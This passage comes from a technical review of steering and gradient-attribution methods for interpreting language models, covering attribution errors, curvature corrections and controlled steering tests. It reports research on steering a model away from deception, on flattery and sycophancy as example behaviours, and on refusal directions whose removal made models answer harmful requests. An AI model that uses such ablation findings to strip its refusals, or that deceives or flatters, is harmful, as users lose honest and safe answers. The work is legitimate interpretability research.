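The score covers only one fixed sentence, so the model could still deceive in other words. Merrill and Srivastava therefore also steered one model at the selected heads for the first 50 tokens it generated, using the mean difference between honest and deceptive sentences. The deception rate fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. This is a smaller change than the patching results might suggest, but the steering was brief and the test used only ten starting points per situation.

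### Why a gradient is not automatically a good push

A push along g raises M more than any other push of the same length, according to the first-order rule. This makes it the best push only if length is a sensible measure of a push's size. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that lengths in activation space depend on the coordinates. If we stretch or skew the activations and adjust the later layers to compensate, the lengths change but the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

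Suppose M has slopes of (1, 1), so the steepest push changes both entries equally. If we rewrite the model to store the first entry at ten times its size and have the next layer divide it by ten, its behaviour stays the same but the slopes become (0.1, 1). The steepest push is then almost entirely in the second entry. In the original units, it is (0.01, 1).

A mean difference doesn't have this problem. If m = (2, 1) in the original model, it becomes (20, 1) in the rewritten one, which is still (2, 1) in the original units. The first-order estimate for a given change in activation also stays the same, because the slope shrinks by the same factor as the change grows.

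*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief et al., 2026) describes the problem as a type mismatch for linear probes at the final layer. A probe vector is a rule for turning an activation into a number, but adding it to an activation treats it as an activation itself. The same reasoning applies to a gradient, which is a rule for turning a change in activation into a change in M.

To convert the rule into a push, one has to choose a distance. Park and colleagues choose the KL divergence. For a small push δ,

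KL divergence ≈ ½ δ · Gδ

where G is a matrix that describes how strongly each direction affects the next-token probabilities. Picozzi checked this formula on 11 small models, and the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The push that raises M by a given amount with the smallest divergence is

δ ∝ G⁻¹g

G⁻¹g resembles Fisher's discriminant, C⁻¹m, but C describes how activations vary and G describes how the output responds. Suppose g = (2, 1) and G is diagonal with entries 16 and 1. Raising M by 0.1 along g takes a push of (0.04, 0.02), which causes a divergence of 0.013. Raising it by the same amount along G⁻¹g takes a push of (0.01, 0.08), which is about 1.8 times as long but causes a divergence of only 0.004. The raw gradient puts too much of the push in the first entry, where each unit raises M more but also disturbs the output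 more.

G often can't be inverted, because the model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens and many directions hardly change those probabilities. Park and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal and take many small steps, recomputing G each time. They steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person forms after the prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe vector directly raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to", while their method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they used a mean difference of activations as the probe, adding it directly often did little damage to unrelated predictions. That fits the type argument, since a difference between activations can be added to an activation.

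### The cost of ignoring the distance

Steering usually happens at earlier layers, where G also has to account for every layer between the edit and the output. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute or approximate this version of G and steer along G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of a concept score. They compared methods at strengths that produced the same shift between verb forms, such as from "run" to "runs", and measured the KL divergence over all unrelated tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each method's divergence to theirs. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains an edit to the activations.

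| Steering method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, recomputed at each step | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |

The raw gradient, which ignores the distance, disturbed unrelated predictions more than the corrected one in all three models. But it wasn't consistently worse than the mean difference. Each row includes only the cases where both that method and FishBack reached the target, so small differences between rows mean little.

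The figures for the larger models cover only early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the advantage over the raw gradient was no longer significant. The correction also takes a few hundred partial forward passes per case, compared with one backward pass for the raw gradient. All three concepts were verb forms, for which Wang and colleagues could list the affected tokens. There is no such list for flattery, so separating the intended change from the side effects would be harder.

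### Learning a direction by gradient descent

Instead of using the gradient once, a researcher can treat the steering vector v as something to train. The model's weights stay fixed. At each step, add v to the activations on a batch of examples, compute M, and move v a little way up the average gradient:

v ← v + η × average of ∇M(a + v)

Here η is the step size. For flattery, M could be the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of a frank one. Subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence on neutral text discourages side effects, and limiting the length of v keeps the push from growing indefinitely.

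If v starts at zero, the first training step is along the average raw gradient. Later steps use gradients from the steered model, so training can correct for curvature that a single gradient misses. The objective depends on the model's output, unlike the loss for Im and Li's classifier, which depends only on how well a direction separates activations.

The objective doesn't require v to match the mean difference or to be a direction the model normally uses. The learned vector and the mean difference can therefore point in different directions, for refusal and for other behaviours. Like a large gradient, a successful learned vector shows what could produce the behaviour. To test whether the model uses v unprompted, we can compare the projections of ordinary flattering and frank replies onto v, and then compute the attribution of v/‖v‖ on those replies.

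*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that only about 1 to 2 per cent of the squared length of learned vectors lay in the tenth of dimensions where activations vary most, compared with about 10 per cent for a random direction. A search through the leading principal components of the activations would therefore miss most of such a vector. But the paper cautions that this small share could still produce much of the vector's effect. If the output were 100 times as sensitive in those dimensions as in the others, measured by G, a 2 per cent share of the squared length would account for about two thirds of the total disturbance.

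Training can also adjust several components together. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) compares learned strengths for individual components with strengths taken directly from attribution scores. Steering with the attribution scores worked on the prompt shown in the paper, but each score treats its component separately. Learning the strengths jointly accounts for how changing one component alters the effect of another.

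The main risk with a learned vector is overfitting. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is enough to raise the probability of the exact replies in a small training set without making the model more flattering. A mean difference has as many entries, but it isn't optimised to raise M on those replies. Learned vectors therefore need testing on new prompts, with the model generating its own replies.

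## Errors and noise in gradient attribution, and how to correct them

An attribution can be wrong for two reasons, and each needs its own remedy. The method uses a single slope to approximate a curved response, which causes approximation error even with unlimited data. Averaging over a limited set of prompts, tokens and settings also adds sampling noise, because a different set would give a different average.

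Suppose removing a praise direction lowers the behaviour score by 1.0 on average, but the gradient estimates of this drop average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.2, so one set of 100 prompts might give an average of 0.5 and another 0.9. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the average is still about 0.3 too low. Exact patching would remove this error, but its results would still vary between prompts, so it needs a large sample too.

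### How much the scores vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this variation in searches for circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a task. Such a search scores each connection between components and keeps the most important ones. They ran these searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for three tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of dates with a later year.

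On the name task in GPT-2 small, patching every connection exactly showed that the effect of a single connection varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Exact patching has no approximation error, so these differences between prompts are real, and an average effect may describe few individual prompts well. Gradient estimates of the same effects added further variation.

Small changes in the scores can produce large changes in the selected circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.48, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The weaker connection will have the higher estimate in about 39 per cent of samples. If the cut-off falls between them, the circuit changes even though the scores have barely changed. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in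 at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure sampling noise. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. In other tests they paraphrased the prompts, changed how they corrupted the inputs, or combined scores by the median instead of the mean. Nearly all these changes produced very different circuits. When they varied several settings at once on the date task, no method was consistently more stable than the others.

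The bootstrap takes the attribution saved from each prompt, resamples these values 100 times, and measures how much a direction's average and rank vary. It takes little compute because it needs no further runs of the model. The resampling should use whole prompts, not separate tokens. The bootstrap can't show how the result would change with new wording or a different baseline, so those need separate runs. It also can't detect approximation error, because every resample contains it.

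### Saturation

A function saturates where it becomes nearly flat, as the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1, does by x = 4. Suppose patching moves x from 4 to 0. The function falls from 0.982 to 0.500, a change of −0.482. But its slope at 4 is 0.0177, so the gradient estimate of the change is −4 × 0.0177 = −0.071, about a seventh of the true value.

Adding a second-order term helps only partly. The second derivative at 4 is −0.0170, so the term is ½ × 4² × (−0.0170) = −0.136, which brings the estimate to −0.207.

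Integrated gradients work better here because they use slopes from the whole path. If we divide the move into four steps, the slopes at the midpoints 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.0285, 0.0701, 0.1491 and 0.2350. Their average multiplied by −4 is −0.483.

| Estimate | Change in σ |
|---|---|
| Slope at the start | −0.071 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | −0.207 |
| Average of the slopes at the two ends | −0.535 |
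| Average of the slopes at four midpoints | −0.483 |
| True change | −0.482 |

The error also depends on the starting point. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for the reverse move, from 0 to 4, is +1.0. This is about twice the true change, while the estimate for the move from 4 to 0 was far too small.

Saturation is common in attention. An attention head takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can read from, and softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its product with the query. If the weight is 0.98, its gradient with respect to the key is close to zero, even if patching the key would halve the weight.

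Their 2024 method, AtP*, makes two corrections to attribution patching. The first recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the later steps. If the behaviour score has a slope of 3 with respect to the attention weight in the example, the estimate becomes 3 × (−0.482) = −1.45 instead of 3 × (−0.071) = −0.21. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and their countries, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

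### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. When the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can make the component look unimportant. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

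The second remedy in AtP*, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because blocking the component's own layer gives zero. In a 24-layer model where the indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, and blocking each of the 22 layers that are neither that one nor the component's own gives 0.02. The average is (2.0 + 22 × 0.02)/23 = 0.11, which is still too low but large enough that the component no longer looks irrelevant.

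Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop had recovered most clearly. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so it needs another explanation, such as cancellation between indirect paths. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when results are averaged over many prompts. For a single pair of prompts, they recommend using both the attention fix and GradDrop. For a whole dataset, they recommend the attention fix alone for attention components and plain attribution for neurons.

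Neither remedy guarantees that the shortlist includes every important component. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the two averages are close over many subsets, the component can't have a large effect. This gives an upper limit on the missed effects at a chosen confidence level, as long as the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

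### Curvature in the later network

Both remedies target particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the total error of the first-order estimate. For a change δ in the activation,

error = ½ δ · Hδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian of the behaviour score. H includes the curvature of everything between the patched activation and the output. For a neuron, it might seem enough to use the curvature of its own activation function, which is easy to compute. But Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent.

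They turn the error term into a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δ · Hδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound. A score of about 1 means that curvature could greatly change the estimate's size or reverse its sign. In the logistic example, R = 0.1362/0.0707 = 1.93, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. However, R still understates the error, which is actually 5.8 times the estimate.

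A low score R also doesn't guarantee that the gradient estimate is accurate, because R uses only the curvature at the starting point. The logistic function has no curvature at 0, so R is zero for the move from 0 to 4, even though the gradient estimate is about twice the true change.

### Correcting for curvature

For an activation with 4,096 entries, H has about 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product. You can get Hδ by computing the gradient g in a way that allows it to be differentiated again, taking the dot product g · δ, and running a second backward pass on that number. The corrected estimate is the first-order estimate plus half the dot product of δ and Hδ. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution.

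The second-order correction can overshoot when the change is large. For example, moving the input of the logistic function from 2 to 8 raises its value by 0.119. The gradient estimate is 0.630, and adding the second-order term changes it to −0.809, which is further off and has the wrong sign.

The multi-step form avoids this by dividing δ into K equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each. The upper bound on the remaining error falls with the square of K, so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter. With five steps, the estimate for the move from 2 to 8 is 0.097.

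Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on the name, fact-completion and date tasks, in models of up to nine billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Plain attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
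| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

The five-step correction works very well on names in Llama and GPT-2. In Pythia, the one-step correction overshoots and doubles the error, and five steps bring it only slightly below its original level. For facts in Gemma, most of the error remains. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so an error of 41 per cent after ten steps is surprising. Either the response changes abruptly along the path, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the exact measurements.

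The paper's text claims larger gains than these, with the one-step correction reducing the top-five error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent. But in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, the reduction was at most 62 per cent. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the date task, which according to a footnote doesn't suit that model's tokenizer. The higher figures match a separate analysis that took medians over all heads, including the many with little effect, but the five largest components matter more to someone looking for the cause of a behaviour.

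### Does the reliability score find the bad estimates?

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated tokens, shows how the reliability score can help. On the name task, it ranks 7th of 144 heads by exact effect (0.765) but 27th by attribution (0.174), so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by attribution would miss it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the one-step correction raises its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

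The score's overall accuracy is less clear, because Zhang and Wang report different figures in different analyses. In one, on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components with a relative error above one half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. Out of 1,000 components, the threshold would flag about 400, of which 144 would have errors above one half, and it would miss about 18 other components with such errors. The AUROC was 0.70.

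In another analysis, the AUROC was above 0.97 once the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects were excluded. In a third, the same threshold flagged only 7 per cent of components in Pythia-410M, compared with 40 per cent in the first analysis. The analyses may have covered different components. Anyone using the score should therefore choose a threshold using some exact measurements from their own model.

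### When a correction costs more than the exact answer

Exact patching of one component takes one forward pass, while a separate Hessian-vector product for that component takes one forward and two backward passes. Integrated gradients computed separately for each head take even more compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps for each head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, compared with 1,024 forward passes for exact patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients this way takes about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

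These corrections therefore save compute only when one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe differentiating with respect to all components at once and reading off each component's part of the product. But each part includes interactions with the other components' changes. Suppose two heads each change by 1, each has a curvature of −0.4, and the cross term between them is 0.6. The correction for patching the first head alone is ½ × (−0.4) = −0.2, but its part of the joint product gives ½ × (−0.4 + 0.6) = +0.1. Multiplying each component's change by a random sign and averaging over several draws can reduce this problem, because the cross terms tend to cancel.

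EAP-IG is a form of integrated gradients that saves compute by moving all components along their paths together. Ten steps take ten forward and backward passes, however many components there are. The scores include interactions between components, because each gradient is computed with the other components changed too.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents Guided-AP, which uses exact patching on some components to correct the estimates for the rest. This works when errors follow a pattern. Many components' errors tend to have the same sign on a single prompt, and the same component tends to have similar errors across prompts.

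For a single prompt, the researcher sorts the components by the size of their attributions, divides them into eight groups, and samples the same small number from each. The researcher measures the error in each sampled component's attribution by exact patching, then uses the median error to correct the attributions of all unmeasured components. The researcher uses the remaining patching runs on the components with the largest attributions.

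The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.14. Adding 0.14 to every estimate would make most of them worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements for each layer of 14,336 neurons. Across three tasks, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same running time to measure only the neurons with the largest attributions. Samples of 32 or 64 components worked better than 16, and 128 gave no consistent further gain.

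The sample has to represent the unmeasured components. When the correction instead used the median error of the components with the largest attributions, it increased the average error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on the name task in Gemma.

These gains are in the average error over all components. Gradient attribution found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma with or without the correction. Guided-AP therefore helps more with estimating the size of effects than with finding the largest ones.

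To analyse many prompts, Zhang and colleagues estimate each component's average error from exact measurements on earlier prompts, then add it to the component's average attribution on new ones. For attention heads on factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These figures aren't comparable with those from the Gemma test, because they use uncorrected attribution as the baseline, which is easier to improve on than the baseline in that test.

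The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because the researchers measured each head mostly on prompts where its attribution was large, and its errors there may not have been typical. Choosing prompts at random would avoid this bias. Where the correction did help, they estimate that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used in the measurements.

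### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) and GIM instead change the backward pass. RelP replaces the gradient with coefficients that pass credit for the output back through each layer by fixed rules. GIM changes how the gradient flows through the softmax and normalisation steps.

GIM targets a form of self-repair in attention. Suppose two earlier tokens carry the same information and a head gives each a weight of 0.5. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. This correctly predicts the effect of patching either score alone, but lowering both scores could move the weight to a third token and lose the information. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects one token compensating for the other, so both receive credit.

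GIM can be less accurate on single components yet useful for finding circuits, because a circuit should contain both tokens' contributions even when the model needs only one of them. In Zhang and Wang's tests on single components, GIM had larger errors than plain attribution in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task in GPT-2, the error was 55 per cent with GIM and 18 per cent with plain attribution. However, in a smaller comparison on 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent.

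Zhang and Wang didn't include GIM in their test of whole circuits, so their results don't show whether it finds better ones. The test does show that a method that is more accurate on single components doesn't always find a better circuit. The multi-step correction found better circuits than joint integrated gradients in five of six settings. In the sixth, the name task in Gemma-2-2B, joint integrated gradients scored 3.29 for how well the circuit recovered the model's performance, and the correction scored 2.15.

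### Do the results carry over to behaviour directions?

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and neurons on tasks with one-word answers. A behaviour direction lies in the residual stream, and a score for flattery may depend on a whole reply, so the errors for behaviour directions could be smaller or larger than those reported here.

The size of the change to the activation is one guide to how accurate attribution will be. When Zhang and Wang replaced the entire residual stream at one layer of Pythia-410M, the median error of plain attribution was 45 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for single heads. For individual SAE latents in two layers of GPT-2 small, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996 before any correction. Projecting out a direction usually changes much less of the activation than replacing all of it, so its errors may be closer to those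 for latents. That reasoning doesn't apply to strong steering, which can move the activation further than any natural difference between prompts.

Normalisation is another source of error in the residual stream. Each layer rescales its input, and the gradient includes how a small change in the activation affects the scale. But replacing an activation with another of similar length hardly changes the scale, so Nanda recommends treating it as fixed. Kramár and colleagues think this would probably help with residual-stream patches but didn't test it thoroughly.

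Attribution can also fail across a whole model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared attribution with exact patching at layers of the part that generates movements. The attribution and patching effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which was not significantly different from zero.

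Instructions with swapped directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. At four layers, attribution predicted almost no effect where exact patching found a large negative one. But leaving out these instructions raised the correlation between attribution and patching only to 0.097, so they weren't the only problem. These models generate movements rather than text, and Wulff and Cangelosi patched the attention output of whole layers, so the result is weak evidence about the typical error for a flattery direction. It does show that good agreement in one model does not guarantee good agreement in another.

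For a direction v, the correction is the second-order term given for steering, ½c² (v · Hv), where c is now the change in the projection. In the earlier example, the slope along v was 1.6 and the projection changed by −2.0, so the estimated change was −3.2. If v · Hv is 0.8, the correction is ½ × 4 × 0.8 = +1.6, which halves the estimated drop. The reliability score is 1.6/3.2 = 0.5.

For one direction, though, a single forward pass with the projection changed gives the exact effect and takes less compute. Gradients are useful when there are thousands of candidate directions. The best check is then to measure the exact effects of about 50 candidates, chosen from across the range of attributions, on the same prompts and compare their signs, ranks and sizes with the gradient's predictions. In Guo and colleagues' tests on SAE latents, the gradient usually predicted the right sign, which is encouraging,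 but those tests also used short answers.

### Choosing a method by budget

The sample of exact measurements also shows whether to add prompts or improve the estimates. Suppose a direction's average attribution is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2, and the sample suggests an approximation error of about 0.05. Adding prompts will then help more than any correction. If the standard error is instead 0.02 and the approximation error is 0.3, adding prompts will hardly help.

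| What the budget allows | What to do |
|---|---|
| One forward pass for every candidate on every prompt | Measure every effect exactly and skip the gradients. |
| A few hundred exact runs per prompt | Use 32 to 64 on a sample from across the range of attributions and the rest on the largest. Add the sample's median error to the unmeasured estimates. |
| About ten forward and backward passes per prompt, plus a few exact runs | Rank the candidates by plain attribution and by joint integrated gradients. Measure those that rank highly on either list. |
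| Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | Use plain attribution to form a shortlist, and treat its sizes as rough. |
| Thousands of prompts with the same candidates | Measure each candidate on a random sample of prompts, correct its average attribution, and check the correction on other prompts. |

If the candidates include queries or keys, their attention weights are worth recomputing exactly whenever there is enough compute for two more forward passes. If missing an important candidate would be a serious problem, it is also worth reserving some runs for patching random subsets of the candidates outside the shortlist.

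## Testing a direction by steering, removal and matched controls

Contrasts and gradients produce candidate directions, but researchers can only learn what a direction does to the output by intervening on it. A single steered run is weak evidence, because the researcher may have picked a strength that happened to work on those prompts, and steering along almost any direction changes what a model writes if the strength is high enough. A sound test uses settings chosen in advance and applies the same procedure to other directions.

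### The order of the test

1. Choose the layer and the strength on the tuning examples, then freeze both.
2. Add the direction on held-out examples and measure the change in the behaviour score.
3. Add its negative at the same strength.
4. Project the direction out on prompts that normally produce the behaviour.
5. Under each intervention, also measure unrelated behaviours and general ability.
6. Repeat the test with control directions.

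In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) followed this order, without the removal step, using mean differences for seven behaviours in four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Raj chose a layer for each behaviour using only the behaviour score on tuning examples, then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the loss of ability within a limit. After that, Raj allowed no changes, even if a held-out result was bad.

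This gave 109 distinct settings with nonzero strength, some steering towards a behaviour and some away from it. The gain is how much the probability of the answer showing the behaviour changed in the intended direction. It averaged 0.125 on the tuning examples and 0.124 on the held-out ones, so picking the best settings hardly inflated the effect.

### What adding and removing show

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and projecting it out tests whether it is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits both claims to the conditions tested. Another feature might compensate for the removed one on other inputs, and adding the direction may bypass the earlier computation that normally activates the feature.

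Steering and removal can give different results even when both are done correctly. Suppose the behaviour score is the larger of the projections on two directions. If both projections are 0, adding 2 along one direction raises the score to 2. If both are 2, projecting out one direction leaves the score at 2, because the other projection is still 2. Now suppose the score is the smaller of the two projections. Adding 2 along one direction when both are 0 leaves the score at 0, but projecting out either direction when both are 2 lowers the score to 0.

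Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that steering and removal can give different results. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough for both in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, and projecting it out made them answer harmful ones. The researchers then built directions for refusal in general by contrasting refusals of harmless questions with helpful answers. In Llama, steering with up to three of these directions improved control and using more helped little, but projecting out as many as five did not reliably stop the refusals. In Qwen, projecting them out changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent.

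The comparison gave adding the directions an advantage over removing them, because Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for adding but projected the directions out over a fixed range of layers, from one third to two thirds of the way through each model. Later layers could have written the directions back in.

Projecting the direction out at every layer prevents this. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model whose replies sometimes derailed. Two versions of the direction, fitted on different halves of the examples, had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Projecting out the first version at all 80 layers cut derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, and projecting out the second cut them from 23 to 5. Projecting out a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed replies. The direction therefore caused much, but not all, of the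 derailment on these prompts.

A direction that detects a behaviour well may be ineffective to remove. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the most discriminative direction in its tests was also the least effective to project out. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that the best directions for reading were often poor for steering.

### Adding the negative

If adding v makes a model flatter more, adding −v should make it flatter less. When both push the score the same way, the likely cause is general disruption. Let Δ₊ be the change in M when we add cv, and Δ₋ the change when we subtract it. The two results split into a part that depends on the sign and a part that doesn't:

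directional part = ½(Δ₊ − Δ₋)

shared part = ½(Δ₊ + Δ₋)

For moderate pushes, the directional part is close to the first-order term, c(v · g), and the shared part is close to the curvature term, ½c²(v · Hv).

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report an example of each kind of result. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters, and steered the model along the probe's direction as it wrote. The score is the percentage of events that changed a relationship. The strengths in the table are multiples of the normal spread of activations along the direction.

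| Model and strength | Adding v | Adding −v | Directional part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | +20.7 | −3.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 8 | −11.7 | −13.9 | +1.1 | −12.8 |

OLMo responded mostly to the direction's sign. In Gemma, adding either v or −v lowered the score because the text degenerated, in 22 of 30 stories with v and 29 of 30 with −v. A researcher who had added only −v to Gemma would have seen the score fall by 13.9 points and might have concluded that the steering worked.

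### Matching the disturbance, not the length

When steering vectors have equal length, a candidate direction may outperform a control only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing their directions at the same KL divergence on neutral text.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match their control directions to the candidate in the same way. They write the divergence as κ. With the matrix G from the earlier KL formula, known as the Fisher information matrix, a small push of strength c along v gives

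κ ≈ ½c² (v · Gv)

Solving for c and putting it into the first-order rule gives

change in M ≈ √(2κ) × (v · g) / √(v · Gv)

With κ fixed, a direction has a large effect only if it changes the behaviour score a lot relative to the disturbance it causes. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the score's gradient is g = (1, 1).

| Direction | Change in M at length 1 | KL divergence at length 1 | Length at KL 0.5 | Change in M at KL 0.5 |
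|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Pushes of equal length along the two axes have the same effect, but the push along the first axis causes four times the KL divergence. When both pushes are scaled to a KL divergence of 0.5, the second axis has twice the effect of the first. The gradient direction ranks first at equal length but below the second axis at equal divergence.

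Computing G is unnecessary in practice. Luo and colleagues ran the model on neutral prompts and measured the average divergence over 16 tokens. They adjusted the strength separately for the candidate direction and each control until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour scores.

The match holds only for the chosen prompts and divergence. In the tests, the divergence grew with the square of the steering strength, as the formula predicts, but the effect did not grow in proportion to √κ. A comparison may therefore give different results at different divergences.

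### Choosing control directions

The simplest control is a random direction, which will be nearly perpendicular to the candidate and often has little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that steering within a plane spanned by two random directions had minimal or no effect in five of six models.

However, steering with a random direction can also change the behaviour. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo with one random direction perpendicular to their candidate, which lowered the share of relationship events by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32. The candidate's effects at strength 32 were much larger (+26.1 and −32.7 points), so their conclusion stands. But without this control, a candidate that lowered the share by 7 points could have been mistaken for a working direction. One control also can't show how much the effects of random directions vary, and another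 might have moved the share by 15 points.

A direction can have a larger effect than random directions without being specific to its task, because other meaningful directions may have the same effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes steering with function vectors, which represent a task, and with comparison directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction, but three structured comparison directions had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67.

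The vector for a competing behaviour is another useful control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares vectors built from instructions that differ only in the ethical framework they name. It also gives a reason to check the cosine between two such vectors first. If they have length one and a cosine of r, their first-order effects at strength c can differ by at most

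c‖g‖ √(2(1 − r))

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. At a cosine of 0.98, the limit is a fifth of c‖g‖, the largest first-order effect that any direction could have at that strength. Two nearly parallel vectors will have similar effects whatever they represent, so similar results tell us little about either.

### A test against 960 controls

Luo and colleagues put one candidate through a much larger test. They built a mean difference for resisting sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured the change in a logit difference on 128 questions. They compared it with three families of 320 control directions:

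- **Random:** directions drawn evenly from the whole space.
- **Main subspace:** random directions within the eight leading principal components of the activations.
- **Scrambled:** directions built from the same contrast pairs, after reversing each pair's difference with a probability of one half.

The candidate raised the score by 4.23 on average.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above the candidate | Adjusted p-value |
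|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Scrambled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

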